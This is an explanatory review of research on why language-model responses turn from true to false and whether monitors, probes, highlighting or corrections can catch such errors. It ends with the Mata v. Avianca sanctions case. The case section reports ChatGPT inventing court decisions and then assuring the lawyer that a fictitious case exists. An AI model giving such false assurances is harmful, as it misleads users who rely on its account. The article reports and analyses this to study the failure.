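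Activation patching is also harder to use in the middle of a response. Two runs with the same text up to a given token have the same internal states there, so copying a state from one to the other changes nothing. If the texts differ, the copied state reflects the different wording, so it is unclear whether that wording or some hidden preference caused any change in the output.

Researchers might get around this by adapting Ruscio and Thompson's pairs of prompts. They could find two wordings of the same request, force the same true opening sentences after both, and keep the pairs in which the model continues with a true sentence after one wording and a false one after the other. The responses would match until the error begins, but the model's internal states would differ because of the prompts. Copying states from the true run into the false run at successive points before the error would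 show how early a patch can prevent it.

If one token decides the outcome, patches should help mainly at the step that produces it. If the model lacks a fact, a patch should help only if the copied state supplies it. Johnson and Huo's formula predicts that changing the balance between good and wrong content with a patch will move the onset of the error earlier or later by a countable number of items.

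## Whether a tip can be predicted before it happens

If a model's internal state changes before its first error, a monitor could detect the change and warn of the error in advance. In the most careful test so far, this worked for repetition loops in two of the three models. For factual errors, the best detectors respond to the wrong words themselves or only several words later.

### Four tasks that people call prediction

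Research on predicting errors covers four tasks, which differ in when the verdict comes and what anyone can still do about it:

| Task | When the verdict comes | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a prompt | Before the first token | Decline, or look up the facts first |
| Early warning | Before the onset | Prevent the error |
| Detection | At or after the onset | Limit the damage |
| Grading | After the last token | Withhold or correct the response |

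*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains a probe to judge prompts. For a prompt $x$, the probe estimates the total probability of all the wrong answers that the model might give:

$$p^* = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is wrong}].$$

If the model answers a question wrongly in 3 of 10 runs, the target for prediction is about 0.3. A single run would give only 0 or 1, depending partly on luck. Akarlar also predicted error rates from the prompt, but the correlation of 0.776 mostly reflected the type of question. A predicted error rate doesn't show where in the response the error occurs. Johnson and Huo propose their tipping number as an alarm that would locate the error, but their tests on real models don't show that it can.

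### What no alarm can know

Suppose a model, from the same text and internal state, continues with a true date in 70 of 100 runs and a false one in 30, depending only on the random choice of the next token. Because the runs are identical before that choice, an alarm raised before it must go off either in none of them or in all 100, in which case 70 of the alarms are false. The best possible forecast is a 30 percent risk of a false date.

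Greedy decoding removes this limit, because running the model shows exactly what it will write. A separate predictor then helps only if it gives a result sooner or uses less compute than that run. A probe on the prompt can do both, since it doesn't need a response. Even after running the model, someone still has to find out whether the text is true.

A detector that goes off after the model has made an error can still keep the reader from seeing it. If a chatbot holds back its latest 20 tokens, it can remove an error detected 12 tokens after it begins, though holding back tokens delays the text slightly. Early warning matters most when the system shows every token immediately, or when continuing wastes a lot of computation.

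### Warnings before repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues developed PREWARN, a test of whether alarms come before a failure or only after it. They applied it to Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The failures were loops that ran to this limit, and the onset of a failure was the first token of the first loop.

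The test itself has three steps:

1. On one set of responses, the researchers find the lowest alarm threshold at which at most 5 percent of the healthy responses set off an alarm.
2. They keep this threshold fixed and run the monitor on new responses.
3. They compare each alarm with the marked onset.

Fixing the threshold in advance matters because a monitor would warn before every failure if it went off constantly or if someone chose its threshold after seeing the results.

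The main monitors were linear probes, which read the residual stream at one layer. The researchers trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. An ordinary probe uses states that the model already computes. An adapted probe also changes the layers below it with small trained matrices, so a second copy of those layers has to process the text. The researchers compared the probes with alarms at random positions and with six rules that need no training, based on the response's length, its repetitiveness or the model's confidence.

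The middle columns below give the share of first alarms that came before the onset, among the loops that set off any alarm:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Adapted probe | Best untrained rule | Random alarms | Median first alarm, ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 72% | 30% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 58% | 36% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
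| Mistral 7B | 26% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes gave a first alarm before most loops began. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, or roughly one or two paragraphs, across the ordinary and adapted versions. On Mistral, the probes detected 99 percent of the loops, but usually after they had begun.

On Apertus, the best untrained rule warned in time in about 28 percent of all loops, compared with about 8 percent for random alarms and 66 percent for the probe. The rule is therefore better than chance, though far behind the probe. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained rule warned much more often than random alarms. That is true of the percentages in the table, but those count only the loops in which an alarm went off, which was about a third of loops for random alarms and nearly all of them for the best untrained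 rules.

Mistral's loops may have started too early for a warning. One of the untrained rules triggers only when a response reaches the length limit, so its delay can be used to work out where the loops began. The median starting point was about token 410 for Mistral, 820 for Apertus and 1,140 for Llama.

### Why the usual scores miss the timing

Most studies of detectors report the *AUROC*, also called the AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector's score for a whole response is usually the highest score it gives to any token, so a high score in the middle of a loop counts as much as one before the loop starts.

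A monitor can have a high AUROC without giving any early warning. The length rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, the highest of any monitor on two of them, yet it never goes off before the last token. On Apertus, the ordinary probe had an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer, but it flagged seven times as large a share of the 256 tokens before the onset at the best layer as at the worst.

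De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the same problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for those it made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

### How far the loop result reaches

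The probes may partly measure how long a response has been running. On Apertus and Llama, a loop typically begins after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses as these got longer. A good additional comparison would be a timer that goes off at the length only 5 percent of healthy responses exceed. If the timer warned nearly as often as a probe, the probe would add little.

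The warnings also generalized poorly to new kinds of prompt. On programming and medical questions, which the researchers had kept out of training, the ordinary probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop but warned in time in only 20 and 12 percent of cases, respectively. The adapted probes did better, and on Apertus they warned before almost all of the 24 loops in this set.

A loop is also very different from a false claim. It can fill thousands of tokens, and the text may become more repetitive before it gets stuck. A false date can take up just two tokens, and the text before it need not be unusual apart from the missing fact. De Negri and colleagues leave factual errors to future work, so their result shows only that early warning is possible for loops in small models.

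### How many alarms are right

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 responses fail. A monitor warns before 18 of these failures, and it also goes off in 5 percent of the 970 sound responses, which is about 48 or 49. The share of these alarms that are right is

$$\frac{18}{18 + 0.05\times 970} = \frac{18}{66.5} \approx 27\%.$$

The other 12 failures may also set off an alarm, but only after the onset. Counting these late alarms as correct would raise the share to 38 percent.

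These numbers are close to the results for Apertus, where about 3 percent of the responses looped. With the ordinary probe's measured rates, about 28 percent of its alarms would be right. On Llama, where about 8 percent looped, it would be nearly half. The same monitor can look useless or excellent depending on how often the model fails:

| Share of responses that fail | Share of alarms that are right |
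|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 84% |

For half of its alarms to be correct when 3 percent of responses fail, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 2 percent of sound responses while still catching as many failures. Scores from test sets with many failures therefore don't carry over directly to everyday use, where failures are rarer.

### Semantic entropy and confident errors

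An early and influential way to catch factual errors was to ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers and grouped those that meant the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. If $p_c$ is the share of probability in group $c$, the *semantic entropy* is

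$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

One of their questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model may answer G12D. If six of ten equally weighted samples answer G12C and four answer G12D, the entropy is 0.67, compared with zero if all ten agree.

Across 30 model-task combinations, the method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treats every wording as a different answer. The models date from 2023 or earlier. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the finished text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer every question three more times. The method can be applied to a short question before the user sees an answer, but in a long response it is applied to claims the model has already made.

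Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same false answer ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to errors that change from one sample to the next, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

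Confident errors are common. *HACK* (2025) looked at cases where a model gave a wrong answer although other tests suggested that it had the knowledge to answer correctly. Models made 9 to 43 percent of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that the same confident errors recur in different settings and that existing remedies do little to reduce them.

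Semantic entropy can fail almost completely when a model fills in missing details. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied models that call software tools, for example to book a flight. If the user hasn't given a date, the model may make one up, often assigning it a probability above 80 percent. Semantic entropy detected such invented details with an AUROC of 0.64, and 0.46 on unfamiliar tools, where 0.5 is chance.

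A tip makes the problem worse, because a wrong turn can make the words that follow it more predictable. Snel and Oh found that the model's uncertainty about the next token separated the first token of a wrong passage from correct text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was barely above 0.5. In the Meitner biography, for example, the model has no particular reason to be uncertain that a title should follow the false claim about a memoir.

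The model computes this uncertainty just before it chooses the token, so a system could in principle pause then. The warning would come only one step ahead. When the token begins an answer, Yeom and colleagues call this the commitment step. But Snel and Oh compared the first wrong tokens with all correct tokens, many of which are in the middle of a phrase and easy to predict. Comparing the first wrong tokens with the first tokens of correct names and dates would be a harder test.

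### Probes for invented names

The best-known detector for long responses uses the model's internal states. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. The researchers had five open models answer thousands of questions that call for many specific facts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not.

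The labels are useful but noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling caught 81 percent of these errors and flagged 16 percent of the unchanged items.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC on four kinds of task was as follows. The adapted probe again includes small changes to the layers below it:

| Task | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
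|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The maths result is surprising because the researchers trained the probes on names and dates, not calculations. In long factual answers, the adapted probe detected 72 percent of the invented items and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the supported ones. Semantic entropy detected 39 percent of the invented items at the same false positive rate.

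The probes also work on text from other models. When one model read a response that another had written, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own text. The probes worked better when the reading model was larger and when the writing model was smaller. Most of the signal is therefore available to any capable model that reads the same text, rather than depending on a hidden state that only the writing model has. This suggests that the probes mainly recognise doubtful claims after they have been written.

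Internal states may also add less than these comparisons suggest. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from a model's output into one strong detector. Adding the internal states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with single measures of uncertainty, which are easier to outperform.

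### Does any alarm come before a factual error?

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes for invented names in a way that discourages early warning. They labelled every token outside a name or date as negative, including those just before an invented one, so the probe learns to give low scores until the invention begins. They scored each item by the highest value on any of its tokens, so a late signal counted as much as an early one. For "born in 2002", the strongest signal may come only at the last digits.

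The alarms in later studies also respond to the error itself, although these studies use more promising language. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes its monitor as an early warning. The alarm goes off within 1.2 tokens of the error's onset on average, and in the example "The capital of France is Zurich", the risk score jumps near "Zurich". The monitor flags the tokens of invented names with a precision of 72 percent (the share of alarms that are right) and a recall of 68 percent (the share of errors it catches). *Look Before You Leap* (2026) finds unusual jumps in an internal signal on the wrong tokens themselves.

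Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe their signal as "reactive, not prescient" because its confidence rises above 95 percent when the model writes the invented detail. It detects inventions well, with an AUROC of 0.97 for Qwen3-4B. It catches 39 percent of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 4 percent for an ordinary probe. But its AUROC drops to 0.65 for a Llama-based model with unfamiliar tools.

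Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the delay directly, on 2,700 responses from the RAGTruth collection. He also calculated how fast any detector could be. Allowing one false alarm per 100 correct tokens requires $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units of evidence. By his estimate, each wrong token supplies about 3.5 units in the features he used, so the average delay can't be shorter than

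$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}.$$

His best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, and they caught fewer than a third of the onsets. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the response, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. Wrong passages in this collection last about 11 tokens on average, so a typical alarm comes after the passage has ended.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a lenient limit. Itkin's responses are about 120 tokens long, so if false alarms were independent, 70 percent of the responses without any error would contain at least one false alarm. PREWARN allows false alarms in only 5 percent of responses, which at this length would mean roughly one per 2,300 tokens.

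Itkin's detectors caught 24 to 30 percent of onsets, which is not clearly better than chance. If the onset is in the middle of a 120-token response, an alarm that goes off at random, on average once per 100 tokens, has about a 25 percent chance of staying silent until the onset and then going off before the end. The detectors were faster, since the random alarm would take about 27 tokens after the onset when it succeeded.

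None of these results shows a reliable warning before a factual error. They don't rule one out either, because most of the detectors weren't trained or rewarded for going off early. If a model runs out of facts over several sentences, a probe trained on the text before the error starts might detect that. PREWARN could test this on long biographies marked with where the errors start, as long as the comparison included a timer and random alarms as baselines.

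### What to do when an alarm goes off

The best reaction to an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In the example with 1,000 responses, stopping at every early alarm would prevent 18 failures but also discard 48 or 49 responses that would not have failed. Starting those responses again would do much less harm. If failures were pure chance, only about 2 of the 66 or 67 new responses would fail, so total failures would fall from 30 to about 14 and hardly any user would lose an answer. But models fail repeatedly on some prompts. If half of the new attempts at the prompts behind the 18 failures also failed, the total would be about 22.

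Resampling also requires some randomness in decoding. Greedy decoding would produce the same text again, and a confident error is likely to recur at any moderate temperature. De Negri and colleagues haven't yet tried stopping, resampling or steering a model after one of their warnings.

Obeso and colleagues tested a system that stops and answers "I don't know" when a monitor flags a token as high-risk. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions without the monitor and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stopping at high-risk tokens made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for ordinary use.

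Correcting the text has produced the largest measured benefit. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used one probe to find factual claims in responses from Gemma 3 12B and another to flag the doubtful ones. The model then kept, corrected or retracted each flagged claim. The researchers had trained it to do this, using further probes to reward good corrections. In use, 85 percent of the flags were right, and they covered 56 percent of the false claims.

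The complete system reduced false claims by 58 percent. Of those percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims after its training, and 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves. The other 35 came indirectly, because the model made fewer false claims after corrections appeared in the text it was writing. The number of checkable claims per response fell only from 64 to 59, so the model wasn't just writing less.

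That indirect effect is relevant to why responses stay wrong, because it shows that a change partway through a response can improve the rest, even if the alarm came after the first error. The improvement could come from removing the false claim, or from the model imitating the correction's cautious tone. Inserting equally cautious remarks next to true claims would help to distinguish these explanations.

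The 58 percent figure warrants some caution because it depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, and because Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the training labels and graded the results. Among the false claims the monitor caught, the model corrected 22 percent, retracted 36 percent and handled the other 42 percent badly.

Looking up a source could correct confident errors that the model can't recognise by itself, but it is expensive. Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking the corrections with Gemini and web search during 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000, while their probes cost about $3,800. An alarm could reduce the expense by limiting searches to doubtful claims, but any errors it missed would not be checked.

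When a model acts through tools, a detector can catch an error after the model writes it but before it takes effect. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector checks each complete command before any program runs it. If the model has invented a detail, such as a date, the detector blocks the command and identifies the detail so that the model can ask the user about it. It identifies the right detail in more than 80 percent of cases.

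A system can also mark the doubtful parts of a response for the reader without changing the text. Suppose a response contains 60 checkable claims, 6 of them false. At the rates Obeso and colleagues measured for long factual answers, the system would mark about 4 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones. More than half of the marked claims would then be true, and about 2 of the 51 unmarked claims would be false.

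## Why users miss a tip and what they can be told

Most chatbots don't mark doubtful claims, so readers have to notice a tip themselves. The writing style is little help, because it stays the same after the response turns wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated chatbot answers recognised errors less often as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

Surveys can't show how many errors users miss. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, 18 percent said they hadn't, and 14 percent weren't sure. Someone who had believed every false claim would honestly say they hadn't encountered any. Researchers therefore plant errors and see who finds them.

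### How often readers find a planted error

The experiment closest to a tip is in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 24 people, mostly in professional jobs, judge 15 answers from GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven, the researchers put an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact.

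Participants judged right answers correctly 71 to 81 percent of the time, depending on length, but wrong answers only 25 to 54 percent of the time. They did worse than chance (50 percent) on short and long wrong answers because they mostly agreed with whatever they read. They did best on medium-length wrong answers, at 54 percent, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that this length may help people read critically. But there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so each figure for wrong answers is based on about two questions, and differences between the questions could explain the result.

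These readers could have found the error by comparing the conclusion with the analysis above it, but a false fact in a biography often contradicts nothing else in the text. Errors of omission also leave nothing visibly wrong on the page, and in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) they were the most dangerous kind. People missed the error and still relied heavily on the reasoning in 27.5 percent of trials with omissions, compared with 14.5 percent of trials with contradictions. People who missed an error trusted the flawed reasoning almost as much as reasoning without errors.

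*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that a correct opening makes readers less careful because it builds trust just before the false part, but the paper includes no experiment with readers. Friedman and colleagues put every error at the end, so they can't show an effect of position either. A direct test would place the same false sentence at the beginning, middle or end of an otherwise true answer.

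*Is That Clear?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. After a chatbot had asked them clarifying questions, participants named the planted error in 23 percent of faulty responses when the error concerned one of those questions, and in 37 percent when it didn't. Perhaps people assume that a chatbot has taken care of whatever it just asked about. Without clarifying questions, participants named the error in 38 percent of faulty responses, reported noticing it in 50 percent, and reported at least suspecting something in 73 percent. So readers often suspect that something is wrong without finding the error.

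### Does highlighting doubtful passages help?

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested the highlighting of uncertain words in a randomized experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. One group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37 percent, and in pink if the probability was between about 37 and 61 percent.

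On the LSAT questions, highlighting made people better at ignoring bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Suppose highlighting reduces the share of good advice that users follow from 80 to 60 percent, and the share of bad advice from 60 to 45 percent. They now make fewer mistakes from following the chatbot, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad, since the ratio of the two shares is still 4 to 3. Bo and colleagues measured this ratio, and highlighting didn't reliably improve it on either task.

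A plain reminder to verify the information did improve it, but only on the LSAT questions. The experiment took about ten minutes, and people may stop noticing a reminder they see every day. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

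Highlighting may work better for facts than for logic puzzles. Bo and colleagues left out factual questions, but they cite earlier work in which highlighting reduced over-reliance when people searched for information. However, highlighting based on the model's uncertainty would miss the confident errors that *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* describes, and readers may assume the unmarked text has been checked. After a tip, it might mark the first wrong word but not the rest of the false passage.

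### What happened in Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case of professionals failing to catch invented text began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for support for his argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

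*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what followed. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. It described the treaty, deadlines and bankruptcy law in general terms and said the answer depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed. It then stated that a bankruptcy does pause the deadline, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for cases, specific rulings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the decisions it cited.

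The invented decisions looked authentic only at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then describes an Anish Varghese who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish".

The first reply may contain a tip. It gave general descriptions before ending with a claim about national law that, Castel notes, conflicts with how courts have generally read the treaty. But Schwartz had asked for an argument, so that claim was partly what he had requested. The invented cases came in later replies, after he asked for cases. The conversation as a whole got worse, but the court's findings don't describe a reply that begins with sound law and then turns to invented cases.

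*Varghese* was fictitious from its first line, but some citations inside it do go wrong partway through. It cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as 516 F.3d 1237, while the real Supreme Court decision is at 516 U.S. 217. It cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* as 330 B.R. 466, while a real decision of that name is at 330 F.3d 111. Both citations are right through the volume number and wrong after it, which suggests that the model had learned part of each citation and filled in the rest.

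Schwartz's account supports the idea that a sound opening makes readers less careful. In a declaration that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he wrote that the first answer "appeared consistent with my pre-existing understanding of the law". But he had good reason to make his mistake look understandable, and Castel rejected other parts of his account.

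### A reconstruction with a toy model

Johnson, Huo and two co-authors modelled the case in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (March 2026). In their version, a lawyer puts the facts (A) and the unsettled legal question (C) into a single prompt, ACCA. The model restates the facts twice, produces six items of correct law, and then invents *Varghese*.

None of the numbers come from ChatGPT or the court record. Johnson and Huo had used the same vectors a month earlier in a general example of their formula. The single prompt also replaces a series of requests, so the model has a tip where the record shows new questions from the user.

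The paper describes the unsettled question as the main source of instability, but with its vectors, C favours correct law, so the unsettled question delays the invented case. The model, which the paper calls a deliberate simplification, illustrates what a tip in a legal brief could look like but isn't evidence that one happened in this case.

### Is this a foreseeable risk?

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* concludes that invented cases are a "foreseeable engineering risk". PSW Science's announcement of a public lecture by Johnson, *AI's Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point* (2025), goes further, calling AI failure a foreseeable and "thus legally liable" product defect.

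People can know that some of a model's responses will contain invented cases without knowing whether a particular response will. There is plenty of evidence that some will. By May 2026, a public database of legal hallucination cases that Blanchard and colleagues cite had 1,434 entries. Failures don't have to be deterministic to be foreseeable in this general way. A tyre manufacturer can foresee that some tyres will burst even if nobody can tell which ones. And even a fully determined failure is unforeseeable in practice if nobody can do the calculation in time.

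The evidence doesn't show that a particular response can be predicted to turn wrong. In real models, tests of the attention formula mainly show whether wrong content comes immediately or later, and most detectors of factual errors react only after the error has begun.

A lawyer needs only the general kind of foresight. Federal rules require a reasonable inquiry before filing, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* accepts that courts don't need its theory to sanction lawyers. In Mata's case, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty because the lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. That search gave him specific knowledge that something was wrong, without any theory of attention.

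A company that sells or runs a chatbot could have a duty to warn users or check citations automatically, because it can foresee in general that some answers will be wrong. It can also be responsible for an answer it could not have predicted. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

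But to argue that a company should have stopped a particular response, someone would have to show that an available monitor would have caught it without blocking too many sound ones. If a court wrongly believed that the formula could do this, it might blame a company for lacking a monitor that nobody can build. A company might also use a reassuring result from the formula as proof that it had been careful. The March 2026 paper notes that courts have no settled product-liability doctrine for AI legal research.

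### Does attention stretch until it snaps?

In April 2025, Johnson and Huo described the cause of a tip as attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". George Washington University told journalists in May 2025 that the AI's attention had been "stretched too thin". In *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026), also from the university, attention becomes "overstretched".

The formula doesn't imply, as this suggests, that a model can cope with only so much text and that a longer prompt is therefore riskier. In Johnson and Huo's example, lengthening the prompt from A to ACCA delays the tip, and in their tests on small models most answers were wrong immediately, when attention had the least text to cover. The word "snaps" is also misleading, because the good content's lead shrinks gradually.

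A more accurate version would be: "As the response gets longer, the model's own words count for more and your question for less. If its training favours a wrong continuation, the response can then turn wrong." This still describes Johnson and Huo's theory, which has not been established as a cause of real errors.

### Does it help to be polite?

Johnson and Huo also use their formula to consider whether people should be polite to a chatbot. They argue that words like "please" are unrelated to the subject, so their vectors should be nearly perpendicular to both G and W and have almost no effect on the tipping number.

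The geometry is plausible because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. But a trained model's vectors aren't random, and Johnson and Huo didn't measure the ones for polite words. Also, by the late layers, the vector for "please" contains information about the words before it, and the vectors for later words can contain information about "please". The late layers matter because Johnson and Huo's later tests gave wrong predictions when they used vectors from the first layer.

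Other experiments show that words unrelated to the subject can change an answer. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly after "Q:" but not after "Question:", or vice versa. When Li, Krishnan and Padman wrote "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Neither experiment tested politeness, and a question that expresses doubt may have a stronger effect than "please".

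To test the claim that politeness makes no difference, researchers could give an open model the same questions with and without polite words, many times each, and record where the first error appears in each response. They should look at individual questions as well as the average, because politeness could help with some and hurt with others. Johnson's public message hasn't been entirely consistent. The minutes of his October 2025 lecture, published by PSW Science, include "please" as an example of how changing a prompt can change the tipping point, though this may be the note-taker's wording. For now, users have no good reason to expect politeness to prevent errors, but the claim that it has no effect is untested.

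The chatbot's politeness may also matter because it affects how people judge an answer, apart from whether the answer is right. Blanchard and colleagues list a 2025 study by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, in which people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed right and wrong answers. As the title indicates, people were less likely to accept the wrong answers when the chatbot was polite.

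### Explaining a particular error to a user

Suppose the user who received the Meitner biography asks why it turned false. Each explanation would allow a different answer, but only after someone had checked that it applies to this response:

| Explanation | What someone would have to check | What they could then tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for attention | Whether changing the attention weights moves or prevents the error | "The true sentences before it helped push the model towards a false one." |
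| Forking token | What the model writes when it continues many times from just before and just after the token | "Once it had written this word, it nearly always went on to a false claim." |
| Earlier error | Whether the false claim disappears when someone corrects the earlier error | "It made this up to fit an earlier mistake." |
| Exhausted knowledge | Whether the model can supply the fact when asked in several different ways | "It probably never learned this fact." |
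| Needless reconsideration | Whether the working states the right answer before the wrong one | "It had the right answer and then replaced it." |

Several of these could be true of the same error. The first check requires access to the model's internals, and Johnson and Huo haven't yet carried it out for a response that turned from true to false. Researchers can do the others without that access, as long as the service lets them restart a response at a chosen token or shows them the full working. For most errors in a commercial chatbot, nobody will do any of these checks. Users can then truthfully be told only that the claim is false, that models are known to produce such claims, and that the cause of this one is unknown.

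### Can a model explain its own mistake?

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. This is one exchange with a chatbot from 2023, but it shows why a model's assurance that a case is real can't replace searching for the case.

Asking the model about a claim in a new conversation can work better, because the false text is no longer in the input. In the snowballing study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims this way. But recognising an error is easier than explaining it, and the reasons GPT-4 gave for its wrong answers in that study were often wrong too. If a model writes that it "got confused" or "misread the question", it is producing a plausible continuation of the conversation. The explanation might be right, but it needs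 the same outside checks as any other.

Follow-up questions may not help users much either. In a small think-aloud study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people were no more accurate after asking ChatGPT further questions.

### Advice with evidence behind it

Sources help more than explanations do. Blanchard and colleagues report that in the larger, controlled experiment from the same paper, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But users have to open the sources. Some decisions cited in *Varghese* are real and correctly cited, yet don't contain the words quoted from them.

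It also matters which claims a reader checks. Suppose a response contains 20 claims and the last four are false. A reader who checks only the first five will find nothing wrong, while one who checks five at random has a 72 percent chance of including at least one false claim. Any claim the reader plans to act on needs checking, wherever it is in the response.

Companies can help by describing where their system tends to fail, instead of only warning that it can make mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task, although the evidence is still limited. For example, a company could warn users of a legal chatbot that it may invent a case when asked for one, and that they should look up every citation in a legal database before filing.
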